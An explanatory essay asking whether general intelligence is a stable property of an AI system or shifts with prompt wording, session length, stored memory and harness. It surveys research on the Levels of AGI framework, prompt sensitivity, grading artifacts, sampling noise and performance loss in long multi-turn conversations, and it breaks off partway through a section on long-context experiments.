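# Whether AGI is a stable property of a system or varies with prompts, memory and session state

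## What would it mean for general intelligence to be a stable property of an AI system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose competence carries over from one kind of task to another, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. Narrow AI lacks this breadth. A chess program, for example, may beat every living player and still be useless for anything else. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). There is no agreed test for whether a machine has general intelligence, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

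The systems now closest to AGI are built around a language model, a neural network whose internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. What the network can do still varies with the wording of the request, the length of the conversation, the notes kept from earlier conversations and the software around it. These systems therefore don't fit well with how people mostly talk about AGI, as something a system has or lacks, much as a person has or lacks a command of French. It is not obvious what general intelligence would be a property of, or whether it would persist from one occasion to the next.

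### The fixed part and the changing part

A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its input is the context: all the text and data it receives when it produces its next output. The context window is the most it can take in. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the next token. The function's parameters, or weights, usually go under the letter θ. Given a context, the function returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the context and calls the function again. A whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, therefore has this probability in a context x:

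p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training changes the model's parameters θ, but ordinary use does not. With θ fixed, the function p doesn't change, but it can return very different values for different inputs. Even if a person would call x and x′ the same question, p(y | x) and p(y | x′) need not be close.

Chance adds a second source of variation. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that the same context can lead to different answers because the program draws tokens at random. If a model solves a puzzle with probability 0.6 under one exact prompt, then in 48% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) one will succeed and the other will fail, with nothing changed between them. The probability could be stable even though individual answers vary, but a single run is poor evidence of what that probability is.

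A model also needs a harness, which some authors call a scaffold. This is the software that feeds the model text and acts on the result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines it as covering the standing instructions, the tools, the route by which tool results re-enter the context, and the trimming of long conversations. Liu's shorthand is "agent = model + harness". Here, "system" means a model together with its harness, tools and stored memory. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between "model" and "system". They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A stored note is neither a parameter nor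 part of the architecture, so under their definitions it belongs to the system.

The line between a model and its harness is clearer in theory than in practice, because a model is always tested with some harness. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) observes that even a bare exchange of prompt and response has a trivial one, consisting of whatever formats the input and displays the output.

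### One puzzle in four settings

One example is a seating puzzle with eight guests, a round table and a dozen rules about who may sit next to whom. The model is the same throughout.

A user first sends the puzzle with no other instructions. The context x contains only the puzzle's text, so the result depends on that text, the model's parameters θ and random sampling. Numbering the rules or asking for step-by-step work changes x, which changes the probability of a correct answer. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that produce a model's best performance.

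The same puzzle might also come up late in a long session. A session is one continuous run of interaction that shares a context, and its session state is everything that carries forward within it, such as earlier turns, notes and perhaps reasoning. Many current models generate private reasoning before they answer. Some harnesses discard this reasoning after each request, while others keep it for the next one, which is called retained reasoning. Late in the session, x contains the puzzle plus hours of other material. If the total exceeds the context window, the harness may replace old context with a summary, which is called compaction, and the summary may omit a seating rule that the user gave early on.

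A long history can help or hurt a system's performance. A similar puzzle solved an hour earlier can serve as a worked example. But *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that behaviour gets worse as histories grow, and suggests this is because training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on convoluted histories unlike those it covered. Liu describes a proof-writing agent, Rethlas, in which the component that writes proofs keeps one continuous context so that it retains partial progress and dead ends. The component that checks the proofs starts from a fresh context every time, because a model is as inclined as a human author to accept its own argument.

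The next morning, the user opens a fresh session and poses the puzzle again. The weights are unchanged, and the context contains nothing from the day before. In Gunsilius and colleagues' formal account, a new run from the same starting materials applies the same mapping from input to output, with a new random draw. Apart from the effect of any standing instructions the harness adds, the odds of solving the puzzle return to those of the bare prompt, however much useful work the long session produced.

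Finally, a model can run in a harness that keeps notes. At the end of each session the model writes down what worked, and the harness places those notes before the next request. In the experiments in *The Memory Trap* (2026), a saved note arrived as an ordinary user message before the task, under a heading that marked it as memory from earlier sessions. *HoMe* (2026) treats the files and indexes that remain after each session as a "persistent memory state", separate from the language model, which stays fixed. Once the stored material is too long to include in full, the harness needs retrieval, which searches it and inserts only the passages relevant to the request. All of this reaches the model as more text in x, so Gunsilius and colleagues count stored notes among the starting materials that a tester has to hold fixed.

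### Four meanings of "stable"

Let S(q, c) be the average score a model would get over many runs of task q under conditions c, where c covers the prompt wording, the point in the session, the stored notes and the harness. Asking whether the ability is stable then means asking four questions, each about whether S changes when one part of c changes.

- **Across wordings:** does the score hold when someone rephrases the puzzle without changing its meaning?
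- **Over the length of a session:** does it hold in the fifth hour as in the first minute?
- **From one session to the next:** does it hold when the context starts afresh?
- **Across harnesses:** does it hold when other software assembles the prompts, supplies the tools and decides what to keep?

Stability in one of these respects does not imply stability in the others. A model could be unaffected by any rewording of a short prompt and still lose a rule when its context is compacted.

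Stability across sessions can mean that a system gets the same score each time, or that it can still use what it worked out before. A system that starts each session fresh, without notes, does well on the first measure but fails the second, and its score is steady because it carries nothing over. A system with good notes keeps what it worked out, so its score rises from day to day. That is literally instability, but it is also what most people would want from an intelligent system. Anyone who requires stability therefore has to specify which changes count against a system and which count as learning.

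Harness effects can be very large on one task and negligible on another. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol questioned directly with the same model inside OpenCode, a coding harness. With the harness, accuracy rose from 94% to 96% on tracing the execution of programs but fell from 44% to 10% on spotting the outlier among many memos. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tested seven models with repeated runs, to compare the gap between harnesses with the gap between runs of the same harness. Averaged over the seven models, no pair of its three harnesses differed. Both results can be true, since large effects in opposite directions cancel in an average, but a striking gap from a single run deserves little trust.

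Harnesses also change while the model stays the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who counted more than two releases a day for popular harnesses. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model proposes edits to its own harness after failed tasks, and an evaluator accepts or rejects them, while the weights stay fixed. Two people who used the same model a month apart may therefore have used rather different systems.

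### What the "Levels of AGI" framework leaves open

A careful definition of AGI might fix these conditions. The best-known attempt at one is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". It reviews nine earlier definitions and sets out six principles. A definition should concern capabilities, not the underlying processes. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, but no physical ones. It should look at potential without requiring deployment, use tasks that people value in real life ("ecological validity"), and mark stages along a path instead of one endpoint.

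The framework grades systems on performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Threshold | General systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
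| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | none |

Critics have mostly focused on the breadth scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that it has only two values, narrow and general, and proposed five. Other definitions have a different emphasis. ARC Prize's emphasis is on learning new skills efficiently, and that of Hendrycks and colleagues is on ten cognitive domains. A finer or different scale would still leave a gap, because generality in the notation above is the share of tasks q for which S(q, c) clears the bar, and Morris and colleagues never fix c. They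 write "model" in some places and "system" in others, and specify no prompt, session length or harness. They raise tool use as an open question for benchmark design, but they mean tools that aid the humans in the comparison.

Two of Morris and colleagues' principles suggest different choices of c. Judging a system by its potential suggests using the best conditions anyone can find, while making tests resemble real use suggests ordinary ones. The same weights can therefore be rated at two different levels. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in theory but perhaps only "Competent", one level lower, in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that get the best out of it.

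"The best conditions" is itself ambiguous, as further figures from *LongHarness Bench* show. If the pass mark is 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol passes a constraint-solving task with 58% when questioned directly, but fails the memo task with 44%. Inside another harness, mini-swe-agent, it fails the first with 42% and passes the second with 100%. A tester who may choose a harness for each task will record a pass on both, and will credit the system with a breadth that neither configuration had on its own. Whoever chooses the harness therefore supplies part of the generality. It seems fair to credit the system if it makes that choice itself, but much less fair if an engineer makes it after seeing the results.

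Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills, a metacognitive requirement, essential to generality. A model with fixed weights can keep what it learns after training only in its context or in stored notes. Whether it meets the requirement may therefore depend on its context and notes, which the definition leaves out.

### Where the property could belong

There are four broad answers to what, if anything, has general intelligence.

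One view places general intelligence in the model. On this view, the weights determine what the system can do, and a poor prompt or clumsy harness hides that ability, as a noisy exam hall hides what a pupil knows. The DALL-E 2 example tends to support this view, as does Liu's remark that stronger models absorb the simpler parts of a harness, which suggests that the harness only makes up for the model's weaknesses. But it is hard to test the model by itself. Liu reports several cases in which a "model alone" failed on a research problem that the same model solved inside a purpose-built harness. However, "alone" there means the company's web interface at its strongest setting, and he elsewhere counts such interfaces as harnesses.

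Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, prefer to test the system as a whole because developers often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and a result for the model alone would not predict how the product behaves. They acknowledge a drawback, that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, which is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *Memory as Asset* (2026) goes further and argues that memory, "rather than models alone", should count as the fundamental substrate of intelligence. Courts already face a similar choice. In a Chinese case over the application AlienChat, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the court held the system's developer, rather than the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because system-level components had elicited it.

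Even if the system is defined to include more components, some conditions remain outside it, such as the user's wording and the time of the session. A third answer is therefore that generality is a relation between a system and its circumstances, much as an electric car's range depends on speed, load and temperature. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) provides part of the case for this view by arguing that a benchmark score cannot belong to the weights alone if a redesigned interface changes what the model accomplishes. On this view, "Is it AGI?" is an incomplete question unless the conditions are specified, and stability is a matter of how much those conditions can change before the answer does.

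The remaining answer is that "AGI" is a poor category, and that a verdict which changes with unstated conditions is a symptom of this. Others doubt the term for different reasons. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes the "Levels of AGI" among "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which start from seemingly neutral aims such as a shared vocabulary, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues for the recommendation in its title. Morris and colleagues offer the start of a reply, which is that individual people are also uneven across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. Whether this point about tasks also excuses variation between conditions depends on how large that variation is. The easiest condition to change is the wording of the prompt.

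## How much does the wording of a prompt change what a model can do?

The best-known wording effect comes from school arithmetic. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems. The model got 17.7% right when the prompt led straight to an answer, and 78.7% when "Let's think step by step" followed the question. The same five words raised its score on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

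The experiment called the model twice per question. The first prompt contained the question and the phrase, and the model wrote out its working. The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the working, then added an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program took the first number in the model's reply as the answer. The baseline skipped the first call. Both versions used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the gap.

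Kojima and colleagues also tried fifteen other phrases on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3% and "Let's think" 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase. So the content of the phrase mattered, but phrases with similar content could still score 20 points apart. The benefit was also limited to certain tasks. On a test of common sense, the original phrase lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

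### Why a few words can matter

A language model has no separate stage for working things out before it writes. Each token comes from one pass through the network, with a fixed amount of calculation. If the context ends in "the answer is", the likeliest next token is a number, and the model has to get there almost immediately. "Let's think step by step" makes worked steps the likeliest continuation instead, and each step then joins the context for whatever follows. If z stands for the working, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

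p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The phrase changes p(z | x), the working that the model tends to write. Good working in the context can make the right answer likely, even if that answer was very unlikely straight after the question. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) tested this by asking pre-trained models to add five four-digit numbers, and found that forcing them to write intermediate text raised their expected success.

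Formatting is a stranger case because changing the punctuation doesn't give the model any instruction. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of the same prompt. It varies the capitalization of a label such as "Passage", the separator after it, the spacing, and whether options are marked with letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts, kept the worked examples the same, and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

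The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models and when prompts included more worked examples. No layout suited every model, so the choice of layout could determine which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time. This is probably because training teaches a model to use any regularity that helps it predict the next token, including regularities in layout.

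### From the prompt into the training

Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning without being asked. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes three stages in this change. At first, prompts drew out the reasoning. Developers then trained models on model-written reasoning that had led to correct answers. Today's reasoning models learn through reinforcement to generate private reasoning before they reply. DeepSeek-R1's training, for instance, included a reward for correctly opening and closing a block of thinking.

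*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the old phrase on three small models from 2024. Its results can be compared with those of Kojima and colleagues, who tested the first two models below, because both studies used GSM8K.

| Model | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 |
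| PaLM 540B | 12.5% | 43.0% | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 |

The gain shrank partly because there was less room to improve. Qwen had only 11.4 points left to gain, and the phrase still removed a fifth of its errors. But Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, gained much more than the other two. Pushkin and colleagues show it stating a wrong answer, reaching the right figure in its working, and then going back to the wrong one. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, wrote its steps first without being told to. Adding human-written worked examples to the prompt, an older practice, now made results worse, and Mathstral scored 74.2% at best with them.

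*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found little benefit from asking for step-by-step reasoning. With all models pooled, the largest gain on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect can still be large for a model that doesn't reason privately before answering. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o got 42 of 100 GSM8K questions right when asked for a direct answer and 90 when asked to reason.

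Ku's own experiment tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, using three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third allowed only a single letter as the reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% with these prompts, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference overall. Requiring a single letter would have made earlier models answer without any working, but reasoning models do their working privately before they reply.

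When Ku switched the private reasoning off, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. Performance therefore still depends on written working, but a software setting now controls that working, where a phrase in the prompt used to. The LSAT result is limited because models scoring 98% have little room to vary. Two small models scoring around 60% showed no significant effect either, though their results were too noisy to rule out differences of two points.

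### Wrong answers or wrong marking?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how the models are tested. Older tests often use rigid scoring rules. Some look for the answer in an exact format, and others compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options instead of scoring a written answer. These rules can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt wording leads the model to express it differently.

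To test this, the researchers gave seven models six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark, and compared rigid scoring with the verdicts of a second language model acting as judge. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the response, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The reported range of 17 points under the judge is impossible for twelve scores with so small a deviation, and may be a typo for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became far more consistent under the judge, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

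Crude scoring rules cause the problem, and a good rule can do as well as a judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found little sensitivity under either method. Pushkin and colleagues report an extreme case of a crude rule distorting the score. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after a particular marker, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number. The solutions were identical, but Qwen had left out the marker.

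The objection also applies to part of the original evidence. One of Kojima and colleagues' tasks asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, so guessing should give about 50% accuracy. Their baseline scored 12.8%, which suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. Changing the phrase that requested the final answer raised the baseline to 53.8% and cut the apparent benefit of step-by-step reasoning from 79 percentage points to 34. The same change made little difference on MultiArith, where accuracy was 22.7% without the step-by-step prompt and 79.3% with it, so that effect looks real.

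The 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues reported is more doubtful. Their main results came from comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which is one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. They found even larger gaps when they matched the text of the answer, but that rule is rigid too. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap would remain if a competent judge graded the answers.

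Hua and colleagues' findings are limited because they tested no reasoning models and their templates mostly changed the instructions around a question, not the question itself. They also had people mark the answers given under all twelve templates for a sample of 50 questions per benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of the sampled questions got the same verdict under every template. The decoding was greedy, so randomness is unlikely to explain the differences. Hua and colleagues take the human marking as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. It seems fairer to say that templates hardly affect average accuracy but can change whether a model gets an individual question right.

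### Prompt effects and chance

In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions 100 times under each of four prompts. The answers varied between repeats even though they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

Meincke and colleagues compared the prompts "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording on one question, and 63 points more often with the other wording on another. These were the largest gaps in each direction among 198 questions, and they did not correct for selecting them, but gaps of that size over 100 runs each are far too large to be luck. The differences cancelled out over the whole test, so politeness made no significant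 difference to GPT-4o's score.

The pass mark mattered more. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions when a pass required a correct answer in most of the 100 attempts, and about 30% when it required a correct answer in all 100. Guessing would average 25%. Removing an instruction about the format of the answer lowered the score by 8.6 points under the strict standard, but by only 1.5 points under the majority standard, which was not statistically significant. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent without enabling it to answer many more questions, although some of the drop could be a marking problem of the kind Hua and colleagues describe.

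Few studies can afford 100 repeats. Suppose that, in one run per prompt, a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly under prompt A and 148 under prompt B, a gap of 4 points. At 70% accuracy the standard error of one score, the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

If each prompt had its own 200 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 4.5 points, so a 4-point gap would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

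Using the same questions for both prompts helps, because the comparison then depends only on the questions whose result changed. Say B got 10 questions right that A missed, and missed 2 that A got right. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for B. But if B had reached 148 by gaining 34 questions and losing 26, a split at least that uneven would occur by luck more than a third of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Ku uses, as do Sclar and colleagues.

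A short test can exaggerate the difference between prompts. On 77 questions, one of Ku's small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference by the usual test. On 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% under the same prompts. When Ku shuffled the answer options for another small model, about 30% of its answers changed between right and wrong, but its score moved by less than a percentage point because 150 answers changed in one direction and 158 in the other.

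The stronger models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of the questions, compared with 35% to 45% for the small models. Ku concludes that the remaining errors of strong models are deterministic, but GPT-5's results don't quite fit that description. Its first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote over the five samples corrected 18 of them. Its score also differed more between two experiments (98.8% and 97.3%) than between the three prompts, though the experiments may not have used identical settings.

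Studies that report the gap between the best and worst prompts have a further problem, because that gap grows with the number of prompts even when none of them has any effect. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, ten equally good prompts would show an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst scores. This problem doesn't affect Sclar and colleagues' main results, because their scoring involved no random draws.

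### Newer models and damaged prompts

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, altered the questions of popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Some alterations were paraphrases, and others damaged the text with typos, missing small words or stray spaces. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.38 points, and the worst word-level damage lowered it by 6.49. GPT-5's score fell by 5.66 and 9.32 points respectively, but it ran with minimal private reasoning. Both models date from 2025 and are no longer their makers' best.

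Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term reflects some questions being harder than others. The second reflects the same question being answered correctly under one version and incorrectly under another. The second term's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

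A quarter of the variance is a small amount when the model is usually right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a quarter of that is 0.0225. Two randomly chosen versions of a question would then disagree at twice that rate, or about 4.5% of the time. For a model that is right 70% of the time, with a share of one half, they would disagree 21% of the time. Both figures are upper limits for the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and could not separate that effect from chance.

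Evidence is mixed on whether private reasoning removes the remaining sensitivity to wording. Under word-level damage to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and still lost 2.38 with it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, typos reduced GPT-4o's correct answers from 90 to 70 even when it reasoned step by step. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a recorded course of action against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more robust to paraphrase but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less robust. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive.

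### What this means for claims of generality

If generality is the share of tasks on which a model's average score reaches some threshold, wording affects it much less than it used to. In 2022, a difference of five words in the prompt could determine whether a model reached a 50% threshold in arithmetic. Paraphrasing changes Claude Opus 4.5's score by a point or less, which matters only on tasks where the model was already close to the threshold. A claim that a current model is competent across a range of ordinary exam subjects therefore doesn't depend much on who phrased the questions, provided the marking is sound and the text is clean.

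The claim is weaker for a single problem. GPT-4o's average score was much the same under "please" and "I order", but on a particular question it could be reliable under one wording and poor under the other. None of these studies repeated that experiment on a reasoning model. Ku's repeated samples suggest that strong models are much steadier, but the samples came from a test on which those models scored almost perfectly.

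It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond the tasks that developers trained for. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* notes that much recent work on reasoning models concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The old phrase lost most of its effect on school mathematics, which is close to that training. Paraphrasing still changes the result on a less similar task, scoring a recorded action against an instruction. AGI is supposed to cover unfamiliar tasks, so the exams with the most reassuring figures are probably the least informative about it. These exams also tend to pose each question in a fresh context, whereas much real work happens late in a long session.

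## Does a model stay as capable when a session grows long?

Hours into a session, the context holds the user's earlier messages, tool output and a lot of text the model wrote, including its mistakes. All of this can affect how well the model does its next task, even though its weights stay the same.

### How a long context can do harm

One problem is finding the relevant facts. To produce a token, a language model uses a mechanism called attention, which scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the fact that matters has a score of s, and n other tokens each score zero, the fact's share is

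e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 8, the fact gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 3% among 100,000. A real model has many attention units and can learn sharper scores, so it may lose much less than this sketch suggests. But text that resembles the needed fact scores well above zero. Late in a session on the seating puzzle, dozens of discarded seating plans that mention the same guests can draw attention away from a rule given in the first hour.

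A model can also answer before it has all the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. In one of the paper's examples, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. Suppose the user mentions the melting only after the model has answered "3 hours". The model might patch that answer instead of starting again, adding 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in 3 hours. The result, 4.2 hours, is wrong because the snowballs keep melting while Jay replaces them.

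Finally, errors in the context can make further errors more likely. Training teaches a model to continue a text the way similar texts usually do, and a page of wrong sums usually continues with another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from good worked examples in a prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls the harmful version self-conditioning.

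### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, school arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces, with the overall request first. In one condition, the model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per condition on 15 models, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

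Every model did worse when the instructions came in pieces, and the average drop was 39% of the original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3% on calling tools and from 90.2% to 64.3% on arithmetic. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. They wrote replies a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. When all the pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting the instructions had not removed much information.

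Laban and colleagues split the drop into lost aptitude and lost reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, which estimates its performance on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a good run and a bad one. With the temperature set to zero, the two models they tested this way still had a gap of about 30 points.

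This split probably understates the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and by the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that solves such a task in only two of ten runs still has an aptitude of 100. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability, though a user who asks once would probably see it as lost ability.

All of these models are now old. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on the same six kinds of task. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The problem has persisted, although the two newest models lost less than GPT-4o, which was also in the 2025 study. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less. Li and colleagues limited each reply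 to 1,000 tokens, which may have left the models little room to reason.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same effect in questions that require chaining several facts together, even when the models could look up documents. Llama-3.3-70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points when each question was given all at once, but only matched it when the questions were given in pieces. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are weaker evidence about the effect of long sessions, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder.

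Researchers disagree somewhat about what the drop means. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have not lost any capability. They attribute the drop to a gap between what the user wants and what the model takes the user to want, and report a method that substantially reduces it. But a further test by Laban and colleagues suggests that this gap explains only part of the drop. They ended some conversations with a message that restated every piece of the instruction. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, up from 59.1% without the restatement but still 14 points below the 90.9% it scored when given the same list in a fresh context.

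### Separating length from content

Those conversations were mostly short, so length probably doesn't explain the loss. Laban and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split into just two pieces.

Li and colleagues tested whether length itself makes a model's answers worse. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. In a sample of 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 6.9 points. The gain was 6.8 points when they repeated the word until each reply was as long as the original, so the harm came from the content of the replies rather than their length.

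However, the model's own replies explain only part of the drop. Blanking them raised scores by just 2.7 points across all 2,973 conversations, while the models had lost 14 to 22 points. On the pass-or-fail tasks, it fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. Scores for calling tools rose by 22.3 points, while scores for writing code fell by 13.3, presumably because earlier drafts were useful. Spreading the facts over several turns seems to lower scores in itself, though it isn't clear why.

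Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, blanking at least one of the replies improved the outcome, so a single earlier reply can matter a great deal. Chance probably accounts for some of the improvements, since they had chosen conversations with poor results and tried blanking several replies in each. When they ran 60 of the most influential blankings three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

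Real conversations show similar contamination. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue logged ChatGPT conversations, and a second model flagged 14.3% of its 729 replies for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier one. In one example, a user asks for code that plots data by a different method, and the model keeps a setting from the old method. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length in 96 of the flagged cases, all the problems disappeared. This is to be expected, because a model can't carry over text that is no longer there. More usefully, they found that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, or better, with about an eighth of the context. Deleting the whole history made the replies much worse.

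Sinha and colleagues found a decline in performance caused by length itself. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. Each turn supplies one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. To separate the possible causes of decline, they rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong.

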